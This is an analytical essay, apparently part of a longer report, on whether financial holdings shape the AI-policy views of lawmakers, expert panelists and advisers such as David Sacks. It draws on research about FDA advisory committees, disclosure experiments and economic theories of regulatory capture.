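An official's position can also influence what the official buys. Wei and Zhou (2025), in *Political Power, Personal Portfolios, and Risks for Corporate Governance*, studied twenty party leaders in Congress who traded shares both before and after taking their posts. After a leader bought a stock, the leader's party was more likely to vote for bills that helped the company. But leaders influence which bills come to a vote, so a leader might have bought shares because he already knew that a helpful bill was coming. Their profits fit this explanation. After becoming leaders, they beat similar colleagues by nearly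 50 percentage points a year, and they did better when their party controlled the chamber.

These estimates cover only twenty people, so they can't be very precise. *Capital in the Capitol* (Chen and Sacerdote, 2026) found that lawmakers' portfolios on average did no better than the market between 2012 and 2023. The two findings are compatible, since twenty unusually successful traders would barely change the average for all of Congress.

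### Lawmakers with AI shares

No published study appears to have compared lawmakers' AI or technology shares with their votes on AI. The closest evidence is suggestive and comes from May 2025, when the Senate was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. *Four senators bought AI stock while Senate considered deregulating AI*, by the Washington ethics watchdog CREW, found that four senators or their immediate families bought Google shares that month. Two of the purchases took place on the day a Senate committee held a hearing with AI executives.

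The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. At least three of the four senators therefore voted against a measure that technology companies wanted. A regression is useless for this vote because only one senator dissented. The vote also came after a last-minute compromise collapsed, so it is a poor guide to what senators wanted a month earlier.

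Future votes may be closer, but finding a comparison group will be hard. Campaign Legal Center's *Congressional Stock Trading by the Numbers* (2025) reports that 48 percent of members owned individual stocks and another 46 percent owned only widely held funds. Large technology companies make up a big part of most American index funds, so nearly everyone in Congress has some money in AI. A researcher would have to compare members with more exposure to members with less.

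### Experts who vote on drugs

Expert panels are more like the advisers who help shape AI rules than lawmakers are, because lawmakers also answer to voters, donors and party leaders. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside scientists whether it should approve a drug, then makes the final decision itself. Committee members disclose financial ties such as shares, consulting fees and research contracts. Each vote concerns one product from one company, known as the sponsor, so it is fairly clear who gains from a yes vote.

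Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, reviewed transcripts of 221 FDA drug advisory committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At 73 percent of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a financial tie. Removing the people with ties would not have changed the result at any of the 76 meetings where the researchers could analyze votes on specific drugs.

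When Lurie and colleagues compared individual votes, they found that members with ties to the sponsor were no more likely to support its drug, though only 11 meetings allowed this comparison. Members with ties to a competitor were 20 percent more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues at the same meeting without such ties. They cast 36 yes votes, compared with about 30 in a simulation in which they voted like their untied colleagues. Simple self-interest would have led them to oppose a rival's product. The researchers suggest that having any industry tie may be a sign that a member is friendlier to the industry, in which case belief is again the confounder.

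The FDA took the same numbers as evidence that money did not bias the votes. It then commissioned a larger study, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), which extended the data to early 2008 and added committees on medical devices and on biological products such as vaccines. The study got similar results and found no evidence that members favored their own financial interests. The FDA had a stake in that result, but the researchers used the original data, which the advocacy group behind the first study had shared with them.

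Financial ties may have changed the outcome of at least one meeting. In 2005 a committee considered whether three painkillers linked to safety risks should stay on the market. Members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93 percent of their votes in the drugs' favor, compared with 56 percent for members without ties. If the members with ties had not voted, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs. Lurie and colleagues mention the case, but it fell outside their study period. One striking meeting that attracted newspaper coverage is weak evidence of a general pattern, but it does show how a modest number of votes can matter when a panel is split.

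### Ties to one company and ties to many

The early studies had too few members with ties to the sponsor. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over fifteen years. She separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors. The odds of voting for the sponsor were 1.49 times as high for members tied only to the sponsor as for members without ties. If members without ties voted for the sponsor half the time, members tied only to the sponsor would do so about 60 percent of the time. For members who also had ties to competitors, the odds were 1.16 times as high as for members without ties, or about 54 percent on the same assumption, but this difference was not significant.

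Pham-Kanter's figures don't establish that the two groups differ from each other. The estimates are imprecise enough that a gap like the one between 1.49 and 1.16 would arise by chance about a third of the time. A real difference would seem easy to explain, because a scientist who advises five companies can help one of them only by hurting the others, and he doesn't depend on any single one for his income. Her most striking result is for members who sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor. Their odds were almost five times higher, which would turn 50 percent into 83 percent, although the plausible range runs from about 1.6 to 15 times. Selection may explain part of this, since companies choose their own advisory boards and presumably prefer scientists who already like their products.

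Later work has not settled the question. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak tendency for members with ties to vote for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, members with ties were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Because the direction of the effect depends on the definition, it is hard to put much weight on either result. They found that members' expertise was a better predictor of their votes. An earlier version of the paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, also reports that average expertise dropped sharply after Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts. Leading specialists attract consulting offers, so a rule against financial ties also removes some of the most knowledgeable people.

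The systematic review *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026) rates the evidence on voting members as mixed. The evidence on members of the public who speak at the meetings is much stronger. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favorable testimony. This is probably more because sponsors choose supportive speakers than because the ties change speakers' views. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to the meeting, and sponsors have little reason to do this for critics.

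### Giving people a stake at random

All of these studies compare people who chose their holdings or whom a company chose, so the views they already held may have influenced who had a stake. Random assignment removes that influence. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 people in an experiment already like technology companies, and a computer randomly picks 500 of the 1,000 to receive shares. About 300 of the recipients will already like technology companies, usually within 15 either way, and so will about 300 of the others. The two groups will also be similar in age, wealth, region and traits that nobody thought to measure. If they later disagree about regulation by more than chance would explain, the shares caused the difference.

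*Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2019) reports an experiment conducted before Israel's 2015 election. Jha and Shayo recruited about 1,300 likely voters and gave a randomly chosen majority of them Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth roughly $50 to $100. The recipients had up to seven weeks to trade. They were about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely than the control group to vote for parties that favored the peace process.

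Greed can't explain this result, because one vote almost never decides a national election and no participant could expect to raise the value of a $100 portfolio by voting differently. Jha and Shayo conclude that following the markets made people more aware of the economic risks of conflict and less opposed to concessions. This is close to the milder version of Beard's theory, and it strengthens the learning explanation for the votes in Congress. But a lawmaker's vote is much more likely to affect the price of his shares, so he could be both learning and protecting his money.

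The study closest to a replication is Margalit and Shayo's *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (2021). They gave people in England money to invest over six weeks, and those who invested in shares moved to the right on questions such as personal responsibility and equality. Neither this study nor the Israeli experiment enrolled legislators. The two share an author and measured different attitudes, so an independent repeat of the Israeli experiment would still be useful.

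### Self-serving bias

Self-serving bias is the tendency to confuse what is fair or true with what benefits oneself. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments that they and their colleagues ran on this bias. Pairs of students read the same file on a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from a driver. The experimenters assigned one student to each side at random. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed what a real judge had awarded and could earn a bonus for coming close. Students playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 more on average than those playing the driver.

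The students seem to have believed their guesses, since the other side never saw them and shading them towards their own side could only lose them money. In a later version, some students learned which side they were on only after reading the file. Six percent of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 28 percent of the pairs who knew their roles from the start. The bias apparently enters while people are reading and weighing the evidence, so they don't notice it.

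An official's sincerity is therefore weak evidence that his holdings haven't influenced him. He may sincerely hold a view that he would have rejected if he had owned something else. Asking him won't help either, because he doesn't know what he would have thought without the shares. The effect should be larger when the evidence is ambiguous, so it is a greater concern for broad questions of AI policy than for whether a drug lowers blood pressure.

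### How disclosure can make advice worse

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this remedy with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). One student saw a jar briefly from a distance and guessed its value, with help from an adviser who could examine it closely. Advisers who were paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more for high guesses suggested about $20 when the student did not know this, and about $24 when the experimenters disclosed it.

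The students who knew about the conflict discounted the advice too little. They guessed higher and earned less than students who did not know. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, or because disclosing the conflict makes them feel they have already been fair enough. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same three researchers, reports later experiments that support both explanations.

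Disclosure can also help when advisers are able to avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, and more of them turned it down when they knew they would have to disclose it. A panel member can similarly sell some shares or refuse a consulting fee. Someone who has spent ten years building a company usually can't get rid of the conflict so easily, so the coin-jar result is more relevant to them.

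The FDA's experience suggests that better disclosure does little on its own. In 2002 the agency began to require more detail about advisory committee members' ties, and Lurie and colleagues found that nearly everyone complied. But members had conflicts, and stepped aside because of them, about as often as before. Nobody has tested whether the added disclosure led members with ties to give worse advice, as disclosure did in the coin-jar experiment.

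### From small stakes to founders

The stakes in these studies are tiny by the standards of AI companies. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee meetings* covers 74 votes by members of one drug committee who had financial ties. Of the 52 cases with a recorded value, 44 were under $50,000. A founder's stake of $1 billion is 20,000 times that amount. The FDA's rules at the time of the first study automatically excluded anyone who had invested over $100,000, or over 15 percent of their net worth, in an affected company. The bailout investors had more at risk, an average of between $185,000 and $590,000 each in financial companies.

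Multiplying the effects by 20,000 would be a mistake, because a probability can't exceed 100 percent and the Israeli experiment moved votes with less than $100. No experiment has used stakes large enough to show how the effect grows, and none will ever use stakes as large as a founder's wealth. Someone who already has several billion dollars may also care less about another billion than a professor cares about a consulting fee.

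There are better reasons to expect a strong effect. A founder usually has most of his wealth in one company, much like the exclusive ties in Pham-Kanter's study, and no ethics office screens him out before he speaks. He also has power, reputation and years of work tied up in the company, which a financial disclosure doesn't measure. The drug studies probably understate how much a founder's interests affect his judgment, because the largest conflicts were removed in advance.

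It is hard to separate the effect of belief from the effect of owning shares among people who join an AI company, and harder among those who start one. Comparisons based on a spouse's pension plan or a group of former investors can't separate the two for a handful of founders, and researchers can't randomly assign people to have founded a company.

The experiments make it likely that a large stake changes how a founder sees the evidence on regulation, but they don't show which rules he will favor. A vote to approve a drug helps its sponsor, while a strict rule for frontier AI could help or hurt a developer.

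## What economic theory predicts about who favours which rule

Beard could easily infer a man's expected gain from his securities, because a certificate like Franklin's rises in value when the borrower becomes more likely to pay. It is harder to predict how a rule will affect shares in an AI developer. A rule that costs the developer money may cost its competitors more, so the developer's shares could rise or fall. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in relation to trucks, oil and power stations.

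### Why an industry might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and design it mainly for their own benefit. An industry can ask the state for cash, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to keep new competitors out. His example was the quota on imported oil, which cost Americans about $5 billion a year. Half that sum in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new company that entered the business.

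Stigler tested his theory on state limits on truck weights. In the early 1930s every state had such limits, and railroads were losing short-distance freight to trucks. If railroads had influenced the limits, states where trains made mostly short trips should have had the strictest ones. Stigler found that states with longer average rail hauls did allow heavier trucks, as did states with more trucks on farms. Together with road quality, these factors accounted for about half the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter of the variation for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

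In his other main test, he tried to predict when states began to license eleven occupations, such as barbers and dentists, from each occupation's size and its concentration in cities. Only 9 of the 22 coefficients were significant, and he admitted that the results were "not robust". These results are thin support for a claim about regulation in general. The truck result is more convincing because the length of rail hauls showed which railroads had the most to lose, regardless of the limits their states had set.

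Stigler also noticed that small companies have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil quota, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8 percent. If legislators favour small AI developers in the same way, they may remove the heavier burden on small rivals that would have made a costly rule profitable for a large developer.

### Who gets organized

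A rule can hurt more people than it helps and still pass. Suppose a rule raises the price of AI services by $1 a year for each of 300 million people and gives five developers $40 million each. The public loses $300 million and the developers gain $200 million. But few people would spend an afternoon writing to Congress to save a dollar, while each developer could pay lobbyists several million dollars and still profit.

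Mancur Olson first set out the theory behind this example in 1965 and summarizes it in *collective action* (2008). A favorable law benefits everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to get it, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. Someone who acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten equal members, but only a millionth in a group of a million. Large groups can organize if they can reward members who contribute, as medical and legal associations do with certification, referrals and insurance.

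Olson adds that the member with the most at stake often contributes most of the effort, and smaller members benefit for free. A large developer that fights a costly rule may therefore be lobbying for its small competitors too. People who might start an AI company in five years are the worst placed to lobby, because they have no association and most don't yet know that they have an interest.

### Raising rivals' costs

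A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors enough. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with selling at a loss to drive a competitor out of business. Raising a rival's costs doesn't require selling at a loss first, and it can be profitable even if the rival survives, because the rival sells less and the company can charge higher prices. They mention mandatory product standards as one method, since a standard may exclude rivals and cost the dominant company almost nothing.

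According to *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984), a company gains from a rule, at a given level of output, only if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the company's average cost. The price depends on the cost of supplying the last units that customers are willing to buy. A flat annual expense, such as a safety audit, does not change the cost of serving one more customer, so it should not affect prices unless it makes a company leave the market or stay out of it.

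Here is an invented example. A rule costs every developer $50 million a year. A small developer with $100 million in sales can't afford this and closes. A large developer, which keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar of sales after the cost of serving the customer, picks up some share *s* of the small one's business. The change in its annual profit, in millions of dollars, is:

0.6 × *s* × 100 − 50

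The company gains $10 million if it picks up all of the other company's sales, loses $20 million if it picks up half, and breaks even at about 83 percent. Whether it has an interest in supporting or opposing the rule therefore depends on a guess about where the other company's customers will go. Some may choose a different large developer or a free model, and others may stop buying.

An executive who owns 2 percent of the large developer has a $200,000 share of the annual gain or a $400,000 share of the annual loss. If investors value the company at twenty times its profits, his stake rises by $4 million or falls by $8 million. These sums are large for most people, but they are less than 1 percent of his stake, which is worth $1 billion if the company is worth $50 billion. A financial disclosure would show the $1 billion, from which a reader could infer very little about what he expects to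 gain from this rule.

The rule looks worse for large developers when there are more of them. Four would together pay $200 million a year to win at most $60 million in extra profit, a net loss of at least $140 million. They could recover the loss by raising prices once the small developer had gone. If their combined sales were $20 billion and no customers left, a price increase of 0.7 percent would bring in $140 million.

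The small developer can also spend money to fight the rule. Suppose it was earning $30 million a year before the rule. It would pay up to that much each year to stop a rule worth at most $10 million a year to its large competitor. If politicians sided with whoever would spend more, the rule would fail. Salop and colleagues therefore think keeping out new companies is a "better buy" than harming existing ones, since a company that has not yet entered the market has less profit to defend.

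Drug approval and bank regulation seem to have worked partly in this way. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's view that large companies can bear the costs of proving a drug safe and effective far better than small ones can. He also thinks the Dodd-Frank Act's costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. The number of small American banks had been falling for decades before that law, so the law can explain only part of the decline. Neither example shows that large companies asked for the rules because of this advantage.

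### Bootleggers and Baptists

Olson's theory doesn't easily explain why people campaign for safety rules, since the benefits go to everybody. They often do so out of conviction. Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained how their campaigns can help companies with other motives. As a government economist in the 1970s, he reviewed proposed regulations and expected businesses to welcome his attempts to cut their costs, but some were afraid he would succeed.

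Yandle compared businesses that profit from regulation to bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally. Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they shut down legal competitors for the day. The two groups didn't have to talk to each other. Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that lasting social regulation needs both kinds of supporter, because neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone.

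The details of a law are the best place to look for bootleggers. The original bootleggers wanted a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but had no use for a ban on drinking it. Yandle's best modern example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required costly scrubbers to clean the smoke from all new coal-fired power stations, even those that burned cleaner, low-sulfur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law, and so did groups tied to high-sulfur coal in the East. Western producers of low-sulfur coal lost much of their advantage. Concern about air pollution can explain why Congress wanted less sulfur in the air, but not why it required scrubbers at stations that burned low-sulfur coal.

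The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, applies this theory to AI. It casts safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the likely bootleggers, while accepting that many advocates are sincere. It argues that developers want protection because competition is fierce. Quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023, and the technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind. These figures suggest a motive, but they also make the strategy less likely to work. With that many competitors, a developer that helped drive one small company out of business could hardly count on getting 83 percent of its customers.

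### Predictions for seven AI rules

The table gives the position each holder would take if they cared only about the value of that holding. A closed developer sells access to its models but doesn't release their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. An open-weight developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Licensing here means requiring government permission to release a frontier model.

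| Rule | Large closed developer | Open-weight developer | Chip maker | Start-up investor | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | For | Against | Against | Against | For |
| Size threshold that exempts small developers | Against | For, if small | For | For | Against |
| Stricter liability for harm | Against | Against | Against | Against | For |
| Compulsory outside audits | Against | Against | Little stake | Against | For |
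| Limits on open weights | For | Against | Against | Against | Little stake |
| Chip export controls | For | Depends on country | Against | For | Little stake |
| Preemption by a lighter federal law | For | For | For | For | Against |

Licensing and audits both cost a large closed developer money. An audit is a fixed expense like the one in the invented example, where the large developers probably lose. But a licensing requirement can keep out every future entrant, including well-funded ones, so theory predicts that the developer will prefer licensing to audits. The prediction reverses if the licensing office is slow, because a developer that releases a new model every few months may lose more from waiting than it gains from reduced competition.

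Large developers should want any rule that passes to cover their small competitors, so they should oppose a size threshold. But a threshold may not protect small companies for long. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will cover many more models as the technology advances, including those of smaller companies. If the threshold is based on computing power, chip makers should also be less keen on it, because developers could stay exempt by using fewer chips.

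Liability is different because the most a company can lose grows with its assets. A start-up with $5 million in the bank can't pay a $500 million judgment, but a large developer can. Open-weight developers have a further problem because they cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied. Auditors gain if developers buy audits to show a court that they were careful, unless injured people can sue the auditors as well.

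Open-weight models are a cheap substitute for what closed developers sell, and Stigler expected butter producers to want their own substitute, margarine, suppressed. For chip makers, free models are a complement, as bread is to butter, because people who download them need chips to run them. Many start-ups also build their products on open models, so their investors should oppose limits on those models.

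Chip makers lose foreign customers under export controls, though the loss is small if they can sell every chip at home. American developers and start-ups gain because their foreign competitors get fewer chips and more are left for American buyers. Theory therefore predicts that an American open-weight developer will support the controls and a Chinese one will oppose them.

The prediction about preemption of state laws is the least certain in the table. Complying with many different state laws is a fixed cost that a large developer can bear more easily than a start-up, so a large developer might prefer to keep those laws. The table still lists large developers as favouring preemption because they would certainly save on compliance, while any gain from their competitors' difficulties is a guess.

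Many real holders belong in several columns. Google sells closed models, publishes open-weight ones and designs its own chips. The prediction for such a company, or for an investor with shares in both a chip maker and a closed developer, depends on how much each part gains or loses, and the table shows only the direction of each effect.

A company's position may also depend on what it expects regulators to do next. Puller (2006) studied companies whose innovations influence future standards. A developer that invents a better safety test may want the government to require it, because competitors would struggle to comply. But it may fear that regulators will keep tightening its own obligations, so its incentive depends on which effect is larger.

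### Whether other industries are the likelier captors

In the same *Framework*, the policy analyst Dean Ball objects to the idea that AI companies will capture their regulators. He says technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He also thinks a central AI regulator would attract many other groups whose income AI threatens, including teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies.

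Ball offers little evidence for his first claim. He says that large technology companies have instead exploited existing rules, and cites Amazon's skill in working around antitrust law. He doesn't count how often companies lobbied for or against barriers. The record may also be a poor guide to AI, because legislators seldom offered to license search engines or online shops, so those companies had fewer chances to ask for this kind of protection. *Law Proofing the Future* uses Stigler's and Olson's theories to reach the opposite conclusion, that companies like Google and Facebook will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them, but it doesn't test that conclusion either.

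His second objection is stronger, and Stigler would probably have agreed with it. The railroads that benefited from truck weight limits were not in the trucking business. Doctors and lawyers have the kind of associations that Olson thought could keep a large group organized. Ball cites a Nevada bill as an example of a rule requiring licensed professionals to review AI output that competes with their work. Such a rule would protect their fees whether or not it made anyone safer.

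In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball imagines how this could happen to a regulator with a narrow job. An office set up to prevent catastrophes finds few to prevent. Parents begin to teach their children with AI, public schools lose pupils, and teachers' unions ask the office to investigate the models. The office has a budget to protect and can rely on broad phrases such as "reasonable margin of safety", so it agrees. The story is plausible, but it depends on several steps all happening. For example, the unions might find it easier to ask for a law about schools instead.

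If Ball is right, a search for AI shares would miss many relevant holdings. A legislator with a stake in a medical practice or law firm may gain more from restricting AI than a colleague with technology shares would gain from promoting it.

### Explanations that fit every position

These theories can explain almost anything a developer does. They can explain support for licensing as a way to keep competitors out, opposition as a way to avoid the cost, and support for a mild version as a way to head off a harsher one, another motive the R Street Institute suggests. Yandle wrote in 1999 that once people know the theory, bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere". He seems to have meant this in the theory's favor, but it is also a reason to be suspicious of it.

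Airlines show the problem. One of Stigler's best examples of entry control was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline since 1938. Seven years after his article, Congress voted to end the board's control over routes and fares. Yandle attributed the change to higher fuel prices, population shifts, new aircraft and published research. He may be right, but he gave these reasons after the event and could presumably have explained the opposite decision too. Peltzman (1989) thought such changes important enough to reassess the whole theory in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*.

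Salop and colleagues suggest that if a regulation could not plausibly raise competitors' costs and bring a company extra profit, then a company's wish to profit this way cannot explain the regulation. Showing that a regulation could do both proves much less, because a rule can protect the public and enrich a company at the same time. They found little decisive evidence that profit-seeking alone explained laws such as those on drug safety.

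A prediction is testable when the analyst makes it before knowing the company's position. For the invented developer, an analyst would write down the cost of the rule, the sales of the companies likely to close and the share of those sales the developer could expect to gain. If that share is below 83 percent, the analyst predicts that the developer will oppose the rule. If the developer then supports it, the analyst has to count the prediction as wrong and can't look for a different motive to explain the result.

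The theory's predictions also have to be more accurate than simpler ones. Companies oppose most rules that cost them money, so someone who always guessed "against" would often be right without the theory. For a large closed developer, licensing and limits on open weights are better tests, because the theory predicts that it will support these restrictions. But a developer that sincerely believed frontier models were dangerous would also want both rules, even if they brought it no profit.

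A large developer that cares only about profit should oppose liability and audits and support preemption by a lighter federal law, while one mainly worried about safety should do the reverse. Amendments can also help distinguish these motives. If legislators exempt small companies from an audit rule, a large developer that supported the rule for profit should drop its support, because it would still pay for its own audits but no longer gain from competitors leaving the market. A developer worried about safety might also object to the exemption if it thought small companies could build dangerous models, but it should still prefer the amended rule to none.

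## Financial records of officials and advisers who shape AI rules

To test an economic prediction about an official or adviser, a researcher needs to know what the person owned when they took a position and roughly what it was worth. Governments require elected politicians and full-time officials to report most of this information, but many of the people who shape AI rules don't belong to either group.

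### What officials have to disclose

Senior US officials and members of Congress list their assets every year and have to report share trades within 45 days. They give values in bands, such as $1,001 to $15,000. The top band starts at $50 million, so a stake of $60 million looks the same as one of $6 billion. The forms cover spouses and dependent children but not adult children.

Disclosure does not stop an official from acting, but a separate criminal law bars executive branch officials from working on matters that would directly affect their own finances, if those matters concern particular companies or a particular industry. The law does not cover the president, the vice president or members of Congress. Officials it covers can get an ethics waiver, a written permission to act anyway, if whoever appointed them decides their interest is too small to affect their work. Members of federal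 expert panels can also get a waiver if the need for their expertise outweighs the conflict of interest, an easier test for a leading specialist to pass.

Part-time advisers face looser ethics rules than ordinary officials. A "special government employee" may serve at most 130 days in any 365-day period, or an average of two and a half days a week. In a letter to one such adviser, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) pointed out that private employers may pay these advisers for the time they spend on government work, which the law forbids for ordinary officials. Many of these advisers file only confidential financial disclosure forms.

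| Who | What the public can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress and senior full-time US officials | Assets and trades, in value bands | Exact values, adult children's assets |
| Part-time US advisers | Waivers, if the White House publishes them | Often the disclosure form itself |
| Members of the European Parliament | Outside income, and shareholdings with implications for public policy | Most other assets |
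| British members of Parliament | Shareholdings above £70,000 or 15 percent of a company | Smaller holdings, exact values |
| French ministers | Assets and interests while in office | Anything they acquire after leaving |

A US senator with $40,000 in Nvidia shares would have to disclose them, while a British member of Parliament with the same shares would not. A count of politicians who disclose AI holdings would therefore make Congress look more conflicted than Parliament even if members of both owned the same investments.

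Disclosure forms are detailed enough to show what full-time American officials own. Olalde (2026), in *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands*, reported that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had tens of millions of dollars invested in the AI industry while he led an effort to open public land to data centers. Burgum has described an "AI arms race" and says the country must outcompete its adversaries. The forms show roughly how much he has at stake, but not whether his investments affected that view.

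### David Sacks

David Sacks became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025 and kept his job at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded. As a special government employee, he did not have to sell his investments or publish a list of them, as Lai and Lowenkron (2024) reported when Trump chose him. The conflict-of-interest law still applied, so the White House gave him a waiver for crypto in March 2025 and another for AI in June.

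The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) counted 708 technology investments in David Sacks's filings, held directly or through his firm, Craft Ventures. The reporters judged that at least 449 had ties to AI. The White House had labelled only 11 of these as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware. Forty-one of the companies have AI in their names.

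Neither classification is very good, and the White House's is the worse of the two. By 2025 nearly every software company was advertising some AI feature, so the reporters' method probably included companies whose value barely depended on AI policy. The White House's lawyers listed the data company Palantir as "software as a service", and they conceded that many of the software companies would probably use AI in important ways later, which is when a policy written in 2025 would affect them. The number of companies is also a poor measure of financial interest, since one stake of $50 million matters more than 400 stakes of $10,000.

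*David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) reports that the waivers describe Sacks's interests as percentages of his assets and never in dollars. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2025), Warren notes that the White House put his stakes in private crypto companies at under 3.8 percent of his investment assets and called them "not so substantial". *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?* (Shontell, 2025) gives his estimated net worth as $2 billion. If his investment assets came to that much, 3.8 percent would be $76 million. For someone with $200 million, the same stake would be 38 percent and presumably too large for a waiver. Judging a stake relative to wealth makes some sense, but it lets the wealthiest advisers keep the largest stakes.

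Sacks's position on state AI laws is the one that best fits his holdings. In theory, investors in start-ups should favor federal preemption of these laws, and he pushed for it repeatedly. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reports that he helped shape the December 2025 executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge them. But someone who owned no shares would want the same order if they thought fifty sets of rules would slow down American companies.

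Sacks's position on chip exports fits his investments less well. He worked to remove limits on foreign sales, negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American chips to the United Arab Emirates, and argued for letting Nvidia sell to China. Analysts thought the Emirates deal could bring Nvidia up to $200 billion. The New York Times suggests that spreading Nvidia's chips would help Sacks's investments by expanding the AI industry. But most of those investments were in companies that use computing power, and selling more chips abroad could leave fewer for them. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by a watchdog group, adds that he held investments in the company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. That company would gain from more exports, but the profile does not give the size of his stake. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said none of his holdings benefited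 from the Emirates deal.

He also helped draft the July 2025 AI Action Plan, which promoted autonomous drones for the military, and held a stake in the drone maker Anduril. That September, Anduril announced a $159 million Army contract for night vision goggles. The company said it had worked with the Army before the plan and won the contract because of its founder's expertise in headsets. This seems reasonable, since the goggles aren't drones and the contract could have added little to the value of a company that investors had valued at about $30 billion that summer.

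The clearest expected gain is from crypto rather than AI. Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, a law on stablecoins, which are digital currencies designed to hold a constant price. Craft owned 7.8 percent of BitGo, which works with stablecoin issuers, a stake worth over $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. If the law raised BitGo's value by a tenth, Craft would gain about $13 million, but Sacks's personal share is not public. Hoffman said that the law "contained no specific benefit for BitGo", which may be true of its wording, but a company can gain from a law that doesn't mention it.

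Sacks says the job has cost him money. He and Craft sold over $200 million in crypto, and he was also selling stakes in AI companies including Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. He says the Office of Government Ethics, the federal agency that advises on conflicts of interest, found none in what his firm kept. His claim about the cost is plausible, because as a special government employee he couldn't postpone the capital gains tax, as full-time officials who sell assets to avoid a conflict often can. He also missed any later rise in prices. The filings omit the sale dates, so outsiders can't work out how much the job cost him. Even if it cost him a great deal, he could still have favored policies that raised the value of what he kept.

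Criticism of his waivers is partly about their scope. Kathleen Clark, a scholar of government ethics, called them "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance. Investors had received waivers before. A list from the White House (2023) under President Biden includes one for Andy Slavitt, a pandemic adviser with interests in three venture capital entities. He could work on matters that affected their finances but not on particular matters in which they were a party. The same list has a waiver for an official who had received $250 from The New York Times for an article. Lawyers who wrote a waiver for $250 were applying a different standard from those who approved hundreds of unpriced technology stakes.

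Shontell makes the best case for having someone like Sacks in the job. She argues that it is better to take AI advice from an experienced investor than from a politician who doesn't understand the business, and that a man with $2 billion probably did not go to Washington to get richer. Drug panels lost expertise after Congress excluded members with conflicts of interest, which supports her first point. Her second point addresses greed, but not whether owning hundreds of technology companies affects how a person weighs evidence. She also calls for "radical transparency", but the waivers fall well short of that.

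Sacks's official role changed in 2026, but he remained influential. According to Reuters, he told Bloomberg Television on March 26 that his time as a special government employee was over and that he would co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reports that the council's members include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The Revolving Door Project counts 12 of the 13 members as industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. In September, Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", and *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI.

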